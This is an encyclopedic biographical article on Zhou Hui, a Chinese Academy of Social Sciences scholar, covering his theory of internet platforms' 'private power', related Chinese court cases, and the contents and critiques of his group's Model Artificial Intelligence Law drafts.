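# Zhou Hui, Chinese scholar of internet and AI law

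## Career and posts at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

Zhou Hui (周辉) is a Chinese legal scholar who studies internet and artificial intelligence regulation. He works at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing. Outside China he is known mainly for the Model Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能示范法), a complete draft statute that he and colleagues wrote as a proposal to lawmakers and that has no legal force. He also writes about internet platforms, especially what he calls their "private power" over the people and businesses that use them.

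Zhou's group released the first version of the Model AI Law in August 2023, and it found English-speaking readers almost immediately. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that follows the Chinese debate closely, arranged a translation. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published it as the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Five commentators discussed the text in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*. They were interested because the Chinese government had announced a few months earlier that it would work towards an AI law, and there was little other evidence of what the law might contain. Graham Webster, who introduced the discussion, called the draft an early indication of how "some influential policy thinkers" were approaching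 the task.

### Posts and ranks

Webster's introduction describes Zhou, as of August 2023, as deputy director of the CASS Cyber and Information Law Research Office (网络与信息法研究室), leader of the team that wrote the Model AI Law, and chair of a research project on AI ethics and regulation. The draft law came out of that project. Its heading identifies the project as a survey of China's progress in building a system for the ethics review and regulation of AI, under a CASS research programme on national conditions.

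In May 2024, Zhou was deputy director of the research office and an associate research fellow (副研究员), according to his signed essay in *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven short essays on AI legislation in a Beihang University journal. The first title is an administrative post. The second is an academic rank at the academy, below research fellow (研究员) and roughly equivalent to associate professor at a university. The author note to Zhou's *技术、平台与信息* ("Technology, Platforms and Information"), an undated book chapter on private power, gives the same post and rank. His late 2024 journal article on platform regulation, *双重秩序视角下的网络平台监管及其制度完善* (2024), lists only the Institute of Law beside his name. Neither publication helps to date a promotion, and his rank may have changed since May 2024.

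Zhou was writing about AI well before the Model AI Law. Yang Jianjun, a law professor at Northwest University of Political Science and Law and the first contributor to the Beihang collection, cites a 2021 book by Zhou, Xu Jiujiu, Zhu Yue and others, *人工智能治理：场景、原则与规则* ("AI Governance: Scenarios, Principles and Rules"). The book came out a year or more before ChatGPT made AI law a popular subject in China and elsewhere.

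The author notes and Webster's introduction give no information on where Zhou studied, when he joined CASS or what posts he held before 2023. They also list no advisory work for ministries, courts or companies, and no office in the China Law Society, the national association of legal scholars. The lack of information on advisory work matters most for judging his influence, since a seat on a ministry's expert panel would probably bring him closer to the drafting of a law than a published proposal does. But an author note is only one line long, so a role's absence from it is weak evidence that he has none.

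### The Institute and its legislative work

Scholars at the Institute of Law do academic research and write proposals for legislation. Zhou Hanhua (周汉华), a senior colleague whose name is easily mistaken for Zhou Hui's, gives the clearest account of the legislative work in an interview with DigiChina, *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). At the time, he was vice president of the Institute and had spent years on proposals for Chinese laws on personal information and on public access to government information.

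Zhou Hui's research office covers the law of networks and information. Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow at the Institute, also comments publicly on this field. Legal Daily interviewed him about the coming AI law for *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Give Priority to Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development"), and he edits a series of reports on internet law, the *网络法治蓝皮书* ("Blue Book on the Rule of Law Online"). Zhou Hui's standing rests more on having led the group that drafted a complete statute than on his affiliation.

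The Institute's proposals are not government policy. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, one of the commentators in the DigiChina discussion, stressed the "non-governmental nature" of the Model AI Law and expected a long and complicated process between it and an actual statute.

### How a scholars' draft can feed into a law

A scholars' draft (学者建议稿 or 专家建议稿) looks like a finished law, with chapters and numbered articles, but has no official standing. It can be very detailed. The first Model AI Law, for example, allows the regulator ten working days for a preliminary review of a permit application. Lawmakers may borrow a draft's structure, copy some of its articles or ignore it.

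The official legislative process runs separately. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes a yearly plan of the legislation it intends to prepare, as does the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws between the legislature's annual sessions. An official draft may then go out for public comment before a vote. Scholars do most of their work before that draft exists, while the drafters are still deciding what the law should cover. According to Webster, some scholars' drafts feed directly into the legislative work and visibly influence the official text, while in other cases the process falters and the scholars' text becomes outdated.

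His example of the latter is a draft law on personal information by Zhou Hanhua's team at CASS. In 2001 China had set up a National Informatization Leading Group under Zhu Rongji, then premier, along with an Informatization Office and an expert committee under the State Council. The programme included new laws, among them the Electronic Signature Law of 2004. In 2003 the Informatization Office commissioned the CASS team to study the protection of personal information. Zhou Hanhua told DigiChina that the team compared the laws of other countries with conditions in China, completed its draft in 2005 and published the research in three volumes in 2006. One reason to want such a law was that the government was preparing to open up its own records, which held a great deal of information about individuals. Another was the European Union's 1995 directive on data protection, which had been influential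 well beyond Europe.

Zhou Hanhua gives two reasons why the effort then stalled. A government reorganisation in 2008 moved the informatization work from the State Council's own office to a bureau inside a ministry, and the project lost momentum. Demand was also weak, because before about 2010 cloud computing and big data were only just emerging and the misuse of personal information was not yet a common complaint.

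In the meantime, lawmakers added crimes involving personal information to the Criminal Law in 2009, adopted a decision on protecting online information in 2012 and revised the consumer protection law in 2013. Zhou Hanhua thought the rules from these years were either too narrow, because they covered a single sector, or too general to enforce. Public pressure also grew. He mentions Xu Yuyu, a young woman from a poor family who had just won a place at college. Fraudsters who had obtained her personal information took all her tuition savings, and her death soon afterwards shocked the country. The official draft of a Personal Information Protection Law finally appeared in 2020, and the law took effect in 2021.

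By that time, according to Webster, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the 2005 draft was no longer suitable, and little of its content appears in the statute. Webster does not compare the two texts article by article, but this overall judgment is plausible because the team was writing when China had no smartphones or sizeable platform economy.

Zhou Hanhua himself also took part in the second effort, as an expert. In a 2018 paper he had argued for "incentive compatibility" (激励相容), the idea that a privacy law should give companies their own reasons to protect personal information, in addition to the threat of punishment. He told DigiChina that the official draft reflected this idea. For instance, it required companies to audit their own compliance but ordinarily let them decide the timing and focus of the audits. Large platforms would also have to set up independent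 supervisory bodies and publish regular privacy reports, with much left to their discretion. He is not a neutral judge of his own influence, and others may have arrived at the same provisions independently. If he is even partly right, though, some of his ideas got into the law fifteen years after his own draft failed to become one.

Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina discussion, recalls that Zhou had also argued for a new agency devoted to personal data. The 2021 law instead gave the coordinating role to an existing body, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Shi describes supervision as still divided among the administration, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others. A scholar may find it harder to win support for redistributing power among ministries than for a rule about audits.

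### Where this leaves the Model AI Law

Zhou Hui's Model AI Law seems to have begun with weaker official backing than the 2005 personal information draft, which a State Council office requested. The heading of the Model AI Law mentions only a CASS research project, and its explanatory note, as Webster reports it, presents the text as a reference for legislative work. A ministry may have made an unpublished request, but nothing in the heading points to one.

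A second group of scholars has written a competing full draft, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in English as Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Its drafters include Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The two groups seem collegial. At least four of the eight authors in the Beihang collection helped to write the second draft, and Zhou's essay on his own version directly follows Zhang's essay on hers. The officials who write the actual law can take a chapter from one draft and a definition from the other without adopting either in full.

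They may not want that much detail in any case. Cheng argues in Yang and colleagues that the provisions of an AI law should be "coarse rather than fine" (宜粗不宜细), with matters such as self-driving cars left to separate legislation. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, expects the eventual statute to follow the same approach and leave many questions open. If they are right, the statute will omit most of the detailed procedure in a scholars' draft, and the draft is most likely to influence the basic structure: who has duties, which activities need permission and which authority is in charge.

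The State Council's 2023 plan included preparing to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee. Its May 2026 plan called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, called for the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allowed. Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that this made the legislation a preparatory item on the committee's agenda, a status that carries no date for a vote.

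A delay of this kind made the 2005 draft obsolete. Zhou's group has planned for one, whether or not it had that precedent in mind. It announced a version 2.0 in the explanatory note to the first version, and version 2.0 was out by May 2024. In his essay that month, Zhou wrote that the ideas and provisions of AI legislation must keep changing as research and practice develop.

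## Research on the power of internet platforms

Zhou wrote about the power of internet companies years before he drafted AI rules. Peking University Press published his book *变革与选择：私权力视角下的网络治理* ("Change and Choice: Network Governance from the Perspective of Private Power") in 2016. Liu Quan (2020), a law scholar at the Central University of Finance and Economics, cites it in *网络平台的公共性及其实现* ("The Public Nature of Online Platforms and Its Realisation"), one of two long articles in which he tests the idea of private power against court cases. Zhou also sets out his theory of private power in the chapter "Technology, Platforms and Information", which is undated and may have been written after the first Model AI Law.

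### From private rights to private power

Lawyers usually distinguish public power from private rights. The state can fine, license and forbid, so public law subjects its decisions to procedures and appeals. Companies and individuals hold rights, deal with each other as formal equals and settle their disputes mostly under private law, such as contract law. Under this distinction, an online marketplace is a private party, just like the smallest seller using it.

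Zhou argues that private parties, not only public bodies, can hold power. The 2016 book, as quoted by Liu, defines power much as Max Weber did, as the chance to carry out one's will even when others resist. This definition does not depend on who holds the power or whether a statute granted it, so a company that can make others comply has power. Zhou calls it private power (私权力) because the company is still a private party.

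In the chapter he explains how a private right turns into a power. He writes that legal authorisation and delegation by public bodies play a part, but that more depends on the advantages some private actors have over others in technology, platform and information. Two competition cases from 2021 illustrate these advantages. Liu Quan (2025) describes both in *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of Internet Platforms' Power to Punish"). The delivery company Meituan had built a data system that automatically detected which merchants had also joined a rival platform. In the case against Alibaba, the State Administration for Market Regulation found that sellers had built up customers, transaction records and reviews on the company's platform and would have lost a lot by moving elsewhere.

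Zhou concludes that the division between public power and private rights has given way to a three-part structure that also includes private power. The state governs the platform, the platform governs its users, and the users may need to defend their rights against both. However, private rights and private power differ in degree. Any shop may turn away a supplier, and the refusal becomes an exercise of power only when the supplier has no comparable alternative. A court applying the concept of private power would have to decide how much dependence is enough to establish it.

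Zhou's chapter lists three forms of private power: network rules, nudges and intervention. His example of network rules is Taobao, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. The current Taobao rules, as Liu summarises them, divide violations into ordinary ones, serious ones and the sale of counterfeits. For counterfeits, Taobao may delete the product, restrict new listings, hold back the seller's deposit, charge a penalty or close the account, depending on severity. A nudge, a term from behavioural economics, steers people's choices without forbidding any of them, for example through the order of search results. Intervention presumably means direct action on a particular user, such as removing a listing. The forms can overlap, as when Alibaba pushed sellers down its search results to punish them for refusing to deal with it exclusively.

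### What a penalised seller can do

Under the cooperation agreement that Liu quotes, a seller on Pinduoduo, a large discount marketplace, owes ten times a product's total past sales if the platform judges the product to be counterfeit. A seller who has sold 200,000 yuan's worth would owe 2 million yuan, which goes to the buyers as compensation. Pinduoduo may take the money from the shop's funds. The platform therefore writes the rule, decides the facts and collects the money. JD.com, a rival, closes the shop and charges 1 million yuan or ten times the shop's entire sales, whichever is higher.

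The seller's natural argument comes from contract law, because the Supreme People's Court has told lower courts that an agreed penalty more than 30 per cent above the actual loss is generally excessive. But two merchants who sued the company behind Pinduoduo over the tenfold charge, in cases filed in a Shanghai district court in 2017, both lost. The court reasoned that the charge was not an ordinary contractual penalty because the money went to consumers, the rule bound many merchants at once, and the amount was not meant to reflect the platform's own loss. It left the businesses themselves to decide whether the amount was reasonable. In later cases, the Beijing Internet Court called such charges punitive contractual penalties and accepted them as a legitimate way to deter counterfeiters.

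Sellers also have few procedural grounds for challenging a penalty. In a Hangzhou case that Liu discusses, the games company NetEase permanently banned a player, who objected that he or she had received no warning. The court replied that the parties had never agreed on one. The E-commerce Law, in force since 2019, does require marketplaces to consult publicly on changes to their trading rules and to publish the changes at least seven days before they take effect. It also forbids unreasonable restrictions on merchants and lets regulators fine platforms that impose them. These provisions are more useful for challenging a new rule than a particular penalty.

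Users sometimes win in court. In a 2021 Shanghai case between a user named Bi and an information company, the court held that a platform should penalize users only as a last resort and in proportion to their conduct. It faulted the company for offering no evidence that the "likes" in dispute had harmed the platform.

If the local market regulator fines the seller for the same counterfeits, it must keep the fine in proportion to the facts and the social harm, and the seller can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue in an administrative case. None of this applies to a penalty imposed by Pinduoduo. Only state agencies, and organisations such as universities that exercise powers granted by law, can be defendants in an administrative suit. In Liu's view, neither penalty rules out the other, so the seller may face both and have better defences against the state's fine, even where the platform's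 penalty is far larger.

This gap is the best argument for Zhou's three-part picture, but the Shanghai cases also show a danger in it. A court may recognise that a platform governs without limiting how it governs, which does not help sellers. The Shanghai court came close to recognising private power when it called the marketplace an organiser of trade and its rules a form of management. It then used that finding to exempt the tenfold charge from ordinary contract law, and applied no public-law limit in its place.

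### Whether the concept is needed

Some Chinese scholars think contract law is enough to deal with platforms' penalties. According to Liu, Zhou Xuefeng argued in a 2023 article that a platform punishing a merchant is simply claiming for breach of contract. Liu disagrees, arguing that damages for breach are meant to compensate for a loss, while a platform's penalties are meant to keep order among millions of users. Liu adds that some of these penalties, such as silencing an account, are unlike any ordinary contract remedy.

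Zhou Hui's theory is compatible with the contract view. A penalty may well be contractual in legal form, but his claim concerns the underlying relationship, in which one side writes the terms and the other can only accept them. The Bi case is harder to reconcile with his theory, because the court arrived at proportionality in a civil suit and thought that platforms had their management powers from statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, a source to which Zhou gives less weight. Judges do not regularly do this, however. When Tmall, another Alibaba marketplace, declined to renew a merchant that had been on the site since 2011, the trial court refused to assess whether the renewal criteria were reasonable, and the merchant lost again on appeal. If judges did regularly follow the Bi court's approach, the concept of private power would explain their decisions, but they would not need it to reach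 them.

Other scholars propose changes within private law. Huang Shaokun (2024), in *平台规则效力判定标准的重构* ("Reconstructing the Standard for Judging the Validity of Platform Rules"), keeps contract law's sanction of declaring a term void but widens the grounds for it. A rule would be void if the platform had exceeded its authority, skipped the proper steps in making or amending it, or written something disproportionate or discriminatory. Ma Hui (2025), in *公共性视角下平台协议的法律规制研究* ("Research on the Legal Regulation of Platform Agreements from the Perspective of Publicness"), relies more on procedure. Ma wants users to take part in making the rules and the platform to hear them impartially before it enforces one. Both scholars accept that platforms have private power, and both give judges and regulators more definite criteria than the three-part picture does.

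Competition law has a stronger record than in 2020, when Liu wrote that users could rarely prove a platform's dominance. In 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and Meituan 3.4 billion yuan, in both cases partly for punishing merchants that worked with rivals. A new concept seems unnecessary for that kind of abuse. The counterfeit seller's case is different because a tenfold charge may be crushing without excluding any competitor. In the abstract of his 2024 article, Zhou describes a platform company as an ordinary market participant that also organises and governs activity on its platform. Most of the seller's complaint is about this second role, whereas competition law deals mainly with the first.

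Another weakness of Zhou's account is that superior technology explains how a company is able to govern its users, but does not justify its doing so. Liu finds the justification in the rights that users give up when they join and in the duties that the state imposes on platforms. He rejects the idea that the state has delegated its power to platforms, because users could then sue them in administrative cases. *数字社会背景下超级平台私权力的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of Private Power of Super Platforms in Digital Society"), an article in a Beijing University of Technology journal, attributes the power to three sources: user agreements, government acquiescence or authorisation, and, closer to Zhou's view, the power that companies give themselves by occupying a technology first. The source matters for regulation, because if Zhou is right that most of the power comes from technology, platform and information,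 better-drafted user agreements will not reduce it much.

Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun (2026) of Southwest University of Political Science and Law make the most direct criticism of this vocabulary. In *数字权力的“第三领域”属性* ("The 'Third Domain' Character of Digital Power"), they argue that dividing digital power into public and private explains too little about who holds it and how to regulate it. They place it in a "third domain" outside both. The criticism applies to Zhou Hui because his account, although it includes three parties, still classifies power by who holds it. For example, Chinese rules require social media platforms to review certain comments before they appear. Under his classification, a platform that blocks a comment under those rules is using private power, although the state required the review. His classification still has a practical advantage, because a user who wants to sue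 over a blocked comment can use it to identify which party made the decision, and would need a defendant even if the power belonged to a third domain.

### The dual order

Zhou returned to the subject in his 2024 article in the journal *Science of Law* (法律科学), published in that year's sixth issue. The 2016 book could have shaped the first Model AI Law, but the article could not have, because it appeared more than a year after that draft.

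The article keeps the three-part structure and adds an account of the rules that go with it. Zhou distinguishes the "legal order" (法律秩序), the rules that the state makes and enforces through law, from the "platform order" (平台秩序), the rules that platforms make for themselves. The counterfeit seller has broken both. The two are also connected, because the law obliges a marketplace to act against illegal sales. A platform that fails to punish a seller may itself be liable, which gives it a reason to be severe.

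According to Zhou, the legal order for platforms keeps getting stricter. His abstract presents this as fact without giving a cause, and events support it: the E-commerce Law imposed a long list of duties in 2019, and two large competition fines followed in 2021. Liu's explanation is that officials cannot inspect millions of online sellers as they would shops in a street, so the state turns its own tasks into duties for the platforms. This is plausible, and it would mean that stricter law can increase private power, because a company required to police its users needs the means to do so.

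Zhou's first recommendation is to divide duties sensibly between public and private bodies and to restrain the power of both. Including public bodies matters because much of the writing on platforms treats only the company as a danger. Kong Xiangwen's *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思* ("Public-Law Reflections on the Structure of Content Regulation on Online Platforms") describes how the state can cause harm. Agencies require platforms to remove illegal content, but the law defines neither the content nor the duty clearly, so platforms may infringe users' rights. Because platforms' decisions look like private acts, they escape the limits that public law would place on an agency.

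Kong's argument also bears on Zhou's second prescription, making platforms active partners in regulation. Partnership makes sense where the company has the data and the technical staff, but it can also let the state act through a body that users cannot sue in an administrative case. Other critics have the opposite worry. *《电子商务法》平台责任“管道化”问题及其反思* ("The E-commerce Law and the Problem of Platforms Becoming 'Pipes'"), an article in a Beihang University journal, argues that the E-commerce Law has left marketplaces too little discretion. The law bans them from deleting reviews, for instance, which deprives them of a tool against fake praise and malicious complaints. Zhou seems to want platforms to keep enough discretion to be useful partners, which makes the restraints in his first prescription more necessary.

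Finally, Zhou recommends that the state hold to a bottom line (底线) and otherwise adjust the platform order with caution. A 2021 official guideline on food delivery, which Liu cites, is a possible example of cautious adjustment. Under it, platforms were to set more moderate targets for couriers and not judge them by the "strictest algorithm", but the companies kept control of the rating systems. Caution can also become the kind of deference to platforms that caused the sellers to lose in court. One Guangdong court told a Taobao user that it was up to users to judge whether the platform's rules were reasonable. The difference between that position and Zhou's depends on where he would draw the bottom line, which the abstract doesn't specify.

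## The first Model AI Law, 2023

In his 2021 book on AI governance, Zhou had already considered what makes AI safe. Yang Jianjun (in Yang and colleagues) cites the book for a minimum list of qualities: technical security, robustness, harmlessness, lack of malice, prevention, protection and integrity. A statute also has to specify who must secure such qualities and what happens if they fail to, and most of the 2023 draft deals with these questions.

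The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences project behind the draft was partly about ethics review, in which a committee examines proposed work before it begins, but the draft covers the subject only briefly. One sentence in Article 40 requires AI companies to carry out such reviews under existing national rules, and a sound review system is also a condition for a licence. Nearly everything else in the draft concerns regulation more broadly.

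The State Council's plan to prepare an AI law probably explains the wider scope. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) dates the plan to 6 June 2023 and version 1.0 of the Model AI Law to 15 August. Ten weeks is very little time to draft 73 articles, so the group had probably been collecting material before the plan appeared.

### The drafting group

DigiChina names only two authors, Zhou and Wang Jun. The draft's heading lists no members, and neither source attributes particular articles to Zhou.

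*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, gives a fuller list for 2025. It has thirty people, with Zhou first, and includes Xu Jiujiu, Zhu Yue and Wang Jun. Xu and Zhu wrote the 2021 book with Zhou and may have worked on the first version of the law too, but the group could easily have grown by 2025. Wang and colleagues write favourably about the Model AI Law, but they are close to it, since at least four of the five are also on the 2025 list.

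*AI Safety in China #1*, a 2023 newsletter issue from Concordia AI, mentions no official request for the draft either. It adds that observers did not generally regard CASS as a key influence on Chinese AI policy at the time. The group may have moved closer to officials afterwards. *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), a report from the regulatory news service MLex, says the drafters of version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation.

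### How the negative list works

Under version 1.0, a company needs a licence before it develops or offers any AI product on a "negative list" that the regulator writes and updates. A company that offers an unlisted product only has to register it with the authorities, which is called filing. China already uses negative lists for foreign investment, and foreigners can invest in any unlisted industry on the same terms as Chinese investors. The AI version is stricter because unlisted products must still be registered.

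If the list included a system for diagnosing cancer, its maker would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge and full-time specialists in quality, safety, human supervision and compliance. It would also need data security and emergency procedures, and would have to submit a safety assessment with its application. The regulator would have 45 days from accepting the application to decide, or 55 with an extension. The company would have to apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users later changed the product's risks. Article 29 refers to a change in risk, not an increase, so read literally it could require a new licence for an update that made the product safer. Operating without a licence could cost the company up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue.

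Filing is much less demanding. Within ten working days of launch, a provider must submit its contact details, a description of the product and its algorithms, and its own safety assessment. The authorities then have 30 working days to issue a filing number, and the product can stay on the market in the meantime. But the duty applies to every provider whose product is not on the list, whatever the provider's size. A registry for all AI products would be far larger than China's existing one, which covers only certain recommendation, deep synthesis ("deepfake") and generative systems and held more than 2,500 entries by August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues.

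The drafters said in their explanatory note that the list was meant to balance safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line, according to a summary by Jason Zhou of Concordia AI for DigiChina. Zhou Hui wrote in his 2024 essay in Yang and colleagues that the drafting group wanted to avoid sorting AI into grades of risk, because AI changes quickly and unclear boundaries between grades would leave companies unsure which rules they faced and raise their costs. With a list, he argued, a company only has to look up its product. Wang Jun argued similarly in 2023 that consumers' distrust was holding the industry back and that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment".

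This advantage depends on having a clear list, and version 1.0 doesn't contain one. Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi both objected that the draft leaves out the criteria for writing the list. Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology after all. Article 23 does require the regulator to consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, destroyed it, or illegally obtained or used it. China's Data Security Law of 2021 grades data in nearly the same words. These criteria suit a database, whose main dangers are theft and tampering, better than an AI system, which can do harm while working as its owner intended, for example by turning away older job applicants. So the critics seem right in substance, even though the draft gives some criteria.

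There is also a problem with the argument against grades, because the regulator still has to judge which products are riskier than others to write the list, and companies can't see that grading. Companies would face the same uncertainty each time the regulator revised the list. Article 73 requires the first list to be published at least six months before the law takes effect, but it sets no notice period for later revisions.

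The competing scholars' draft of 2024 sets criteria in the statute instead of using a negative list, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* notes. Zhang Linghan explains in Yang and colleagues that special duties would apply to "critical AI" (关键人工智能): AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain capability level. These categories also have unclear boundaries, but a company could at least argue from the text of the law that its product falls outside them.

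### Developers, providers and users

Version 1.0 separates developers, who design and train AI, from providers, who offer it to others. To prevent bias, for instance, the developer must check training data and model design, while the provider must manage the running service's inputs and outputs. After a security incident, the provider must deal with the problem, report it to the authorities and notify the developer. The provider must also tell users, unless it can prevent any real harm to them. If the developer traces the fault to its own work, it must warn its other providers and suspend the product until it has solved the problem. This is one of the more useful rules in the draft, because dozens of services may use the same faulty model without their operators knowing of each other.

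Qiheng Chen, another DigiChina commentator, thought the division was a major improvement on the government's generative AI rules, which treat everyone in the supply chain as a service provider. He also expected it to stop developers from evading responsibility by citing business secrecy. That is doubtful, since Article 38 requires developers to share their risk records only if trade secrets stay protected.

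The definitions also need work. In the Chinese text, a developer is a person or organisation that engages *only* (仅) in research and development. Read literally, this excludes a company that trains a model and also runs its own chatbot, so the company escapes the developer's duties. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant this, because many of the leading AI companies do both.

Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, focused on how the Model AI Law overlaps with data protection law. He thought companies could incorporate many of the new duties into work they already do, such as impact assessments and privacy notices. He expected more trouble from the duplicate filings and security assessments, and from the different ways the two sets of rules divide responsibility. For example, if a bank buys credit-scoring software, the Personal Information Protection Law gives the bank the main responsibility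 because it decides why and how to use applicants' data, while the software company only processes the data for it. The Model AI Law gives most of the duties to the software company, as the provider, and treats the bank as a user. Their contract would have to fit both sets of rules.

Article 36 lets "users" demand an explanation of decisions that seriously affect individuals, but in the case of the rejected loan applicant, the user is the bank. The applicant would have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law, whose provisions on automated decisions nobody had yet enforced, as far as Dorwart knew. Article 66 would help the applicant somewhat in court, because it covers affected individuals as well as users. Under that article, a developer or provider that fails in its duties and causes damage must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault.

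Chen's own objection concerned open-source models, which their makers publish for others to run and modify. Article 71 defines a provider as anyone who offers AI to the public, even without a commercial purpose. A student who posts a small model online would therefore have to file it, keep its logs and audit it at least every two years. Chen pointed out that such contributors may lack the resources to comply, and that open models put competitive pressure on dominant firms, which usually keep their best models to themselves. Version 1.0 encourages open-source platforms and communities in its chapter on support for AI but does not exempt them from any requirements.

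### Foundation models and human control

Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. The draft doesn't define the term. These developers must manage risks to national security and the public, set fair rules for the companies that use their models, and stop serving any that seriously break the law. They must also publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development.

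Article 43 lists the yearly report and the independent body as separate duties of the developer, so the company would write its own report. Jason Zhou and Concordia AI both describe the report as the body's work. The body would supervise, but the article gives it no power to stop a project or publish its findings.

Much of this repeats Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires large internet platforms to set up a mainly external supervisory body, write fair rules for the businesses on the platform, stop serving serious offenders and publish regular reports on data protection. Version 1.0 applies these duties to developers of foundation models instead of platforms. Chen described the same role and called these companies "gate-keepers", but did not mention Article 58.

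The provisions on human control apply to products on the negative list. Under Article 25, an applicant for a licence must employ specialists in human supervision and have "safe and controllable" technical safeguards. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people can intervene or take over at any time while a product runs on its own. Concordia AI interprets these clauses as a sign of concern about losing control of advanced AI. It also points to the drafters' accompanying statement, which mentions the "emergent" (涌现) properties of models, meaning unplanned abilities that appear as models grow. China's ambassador to the United Nations also raised the issue of control that summer, telling the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

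The articles themselves are weaker evidence. A driverless car with a working brake pedal would meet the takeover requirement, and "safe and controllable" is a stock phrase in Chinese technology policy. Concordia AI itself suspects that the draft's safety assessments are mostly about cybersecurity, privacy and discrimination. The rules would cover an advanced model only if the regulator put it on the list. Even then, the duty to allow a human takeover applies to the provider. Article 42, which covers developers of listed products, contains no equivalent duty for a model still in training.

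### A National AI Office

A new National AI Office would be the regulator, with counterparts in the provinces and larger cities. It would write rules and standards, issue licences, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations. It could call in a company after an incident, order an outside audit and suspend the activity. In serious cases it could fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue.

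The office would also be responsible for developing the industry, and the draft gives it several ways to be lenient. It would list minor offences that carry no penalty and set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision with reduced liability. A company that broke the rules could avoid punishment by passing an evaluation of its compliance system. These provisions fit the drafters' wish to keep costs down, but they give considerable discretion to an agency that has reason to want AI companies to succeed.

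Zhou argued in his 2024 essay that a single office would prevent what Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing the water" (九龙治水), where several authorities supervise the same thing. Shi doubted that a new agency would be enough. She argued that it would need concrete powers of its own, and that the law would also have to limit the bodies that already have an interest in AI. Version 1.0 goes a long way towards meeting her first condition but hardly addresses the second. Article 12 asks other departments to cooperate "based on their respective responsibilities", which leaves those responsibilities unchanged. The Cyberspace Administration would presumably keep its algorithm registry and the Ministry of Science and Technology its ethics reviews, so the office could become one more authority with overlapping duties.

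Chen thought nobody could define the office's boundaries without first deciding which AI harms existing laws don't cover. The draft doesn't attempt this. For safety evaluations, ethics reviews and national security reviews, it refers companies to existing national rules. More than a year later, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI Legislation: European Experience and a Chinese Path"), still listed uncertainty over who regulates AI as one of the five main problems in Chinese AI legislation.

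### Version 1.1

Version 1.0 has several cross-reference errors. Article 63 punishes unlicensed activity as a violation of Article 32, which is about answering questions from the public, but the licence requirement is in Article 24. The general penalties in Article 61 cover violations of Articles 34 to 51. That range omits the duty in Article 33 to test a product before releasing it, and includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's own tasks.

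The group issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, just over three weeks after version 1.0. In a short notice, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), the American law firm Akin describes it as an update that specifies safety issues and the distribution of responsibilities, and says that further revisions are expected. That description would fit version 1.0 equally well, and Akin does not identify any changed articles. Wang and colleagues list the changes between versions 1.0 and 2.0 but none specific to 1.1. The short interval and the numbering suggest that the changes were minor corrections.

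The DigiChina discussion includes no reply from Zhou's group, but version 2.0 soon addressed Chen's complaint about open source. It reduced liability for free open-source AI and dropped the filing duty for providers with few users.

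## The revised Model AI Law and his case for it, 2024 to 2026

Zhou's group released version 2.0 on 16 April 2024, eight months after the first version and a month after a second team of scholars published its own complete draft. CASS and the Internet Society of China hosted the launch with Tsinghua, Tongji and other universities, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The group also issued a multilingual edition, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), partly to show companies what complying with such a law might involve.

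Zhou explained the revision in a May 2024 essay, part of a publication by Yang and colleagues. A group wrote the drafts, so the essay is a better guide to his own reasons.

### A law for development as well as safety

Like almost every Chinese scholar of AI law, Zhou wants the law to balance development and safety, and he uses the stock phrasing that each promotes the other. More specifically, he wants the law to remove obstacles to AI development, tolerate some failures in innovation and make regulation predictable. Where experts can't yet settle a question, he wants it to state a general direction and leave room for the details.

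He also thinks China needs a statute because its existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they can regulate and how. Under its own rules, a ministry can punish a company with warnings, public criticism and modest fines, whereas version 1.0 of the Model AI Law allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of revenue. A ministry also cannot create a copyright exception or a new tax credit, both of which Zhou wants.

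He objects to risk grades out of the same concern with predictability, because unclear grades upset companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. For example, if the law puts stricter duties on "high-risk" AI without defining it clearly, a company that plans to sell software for screening job applications has to guess whether its product will count. It may hire compliance staff it doesn't need, or drop the product.

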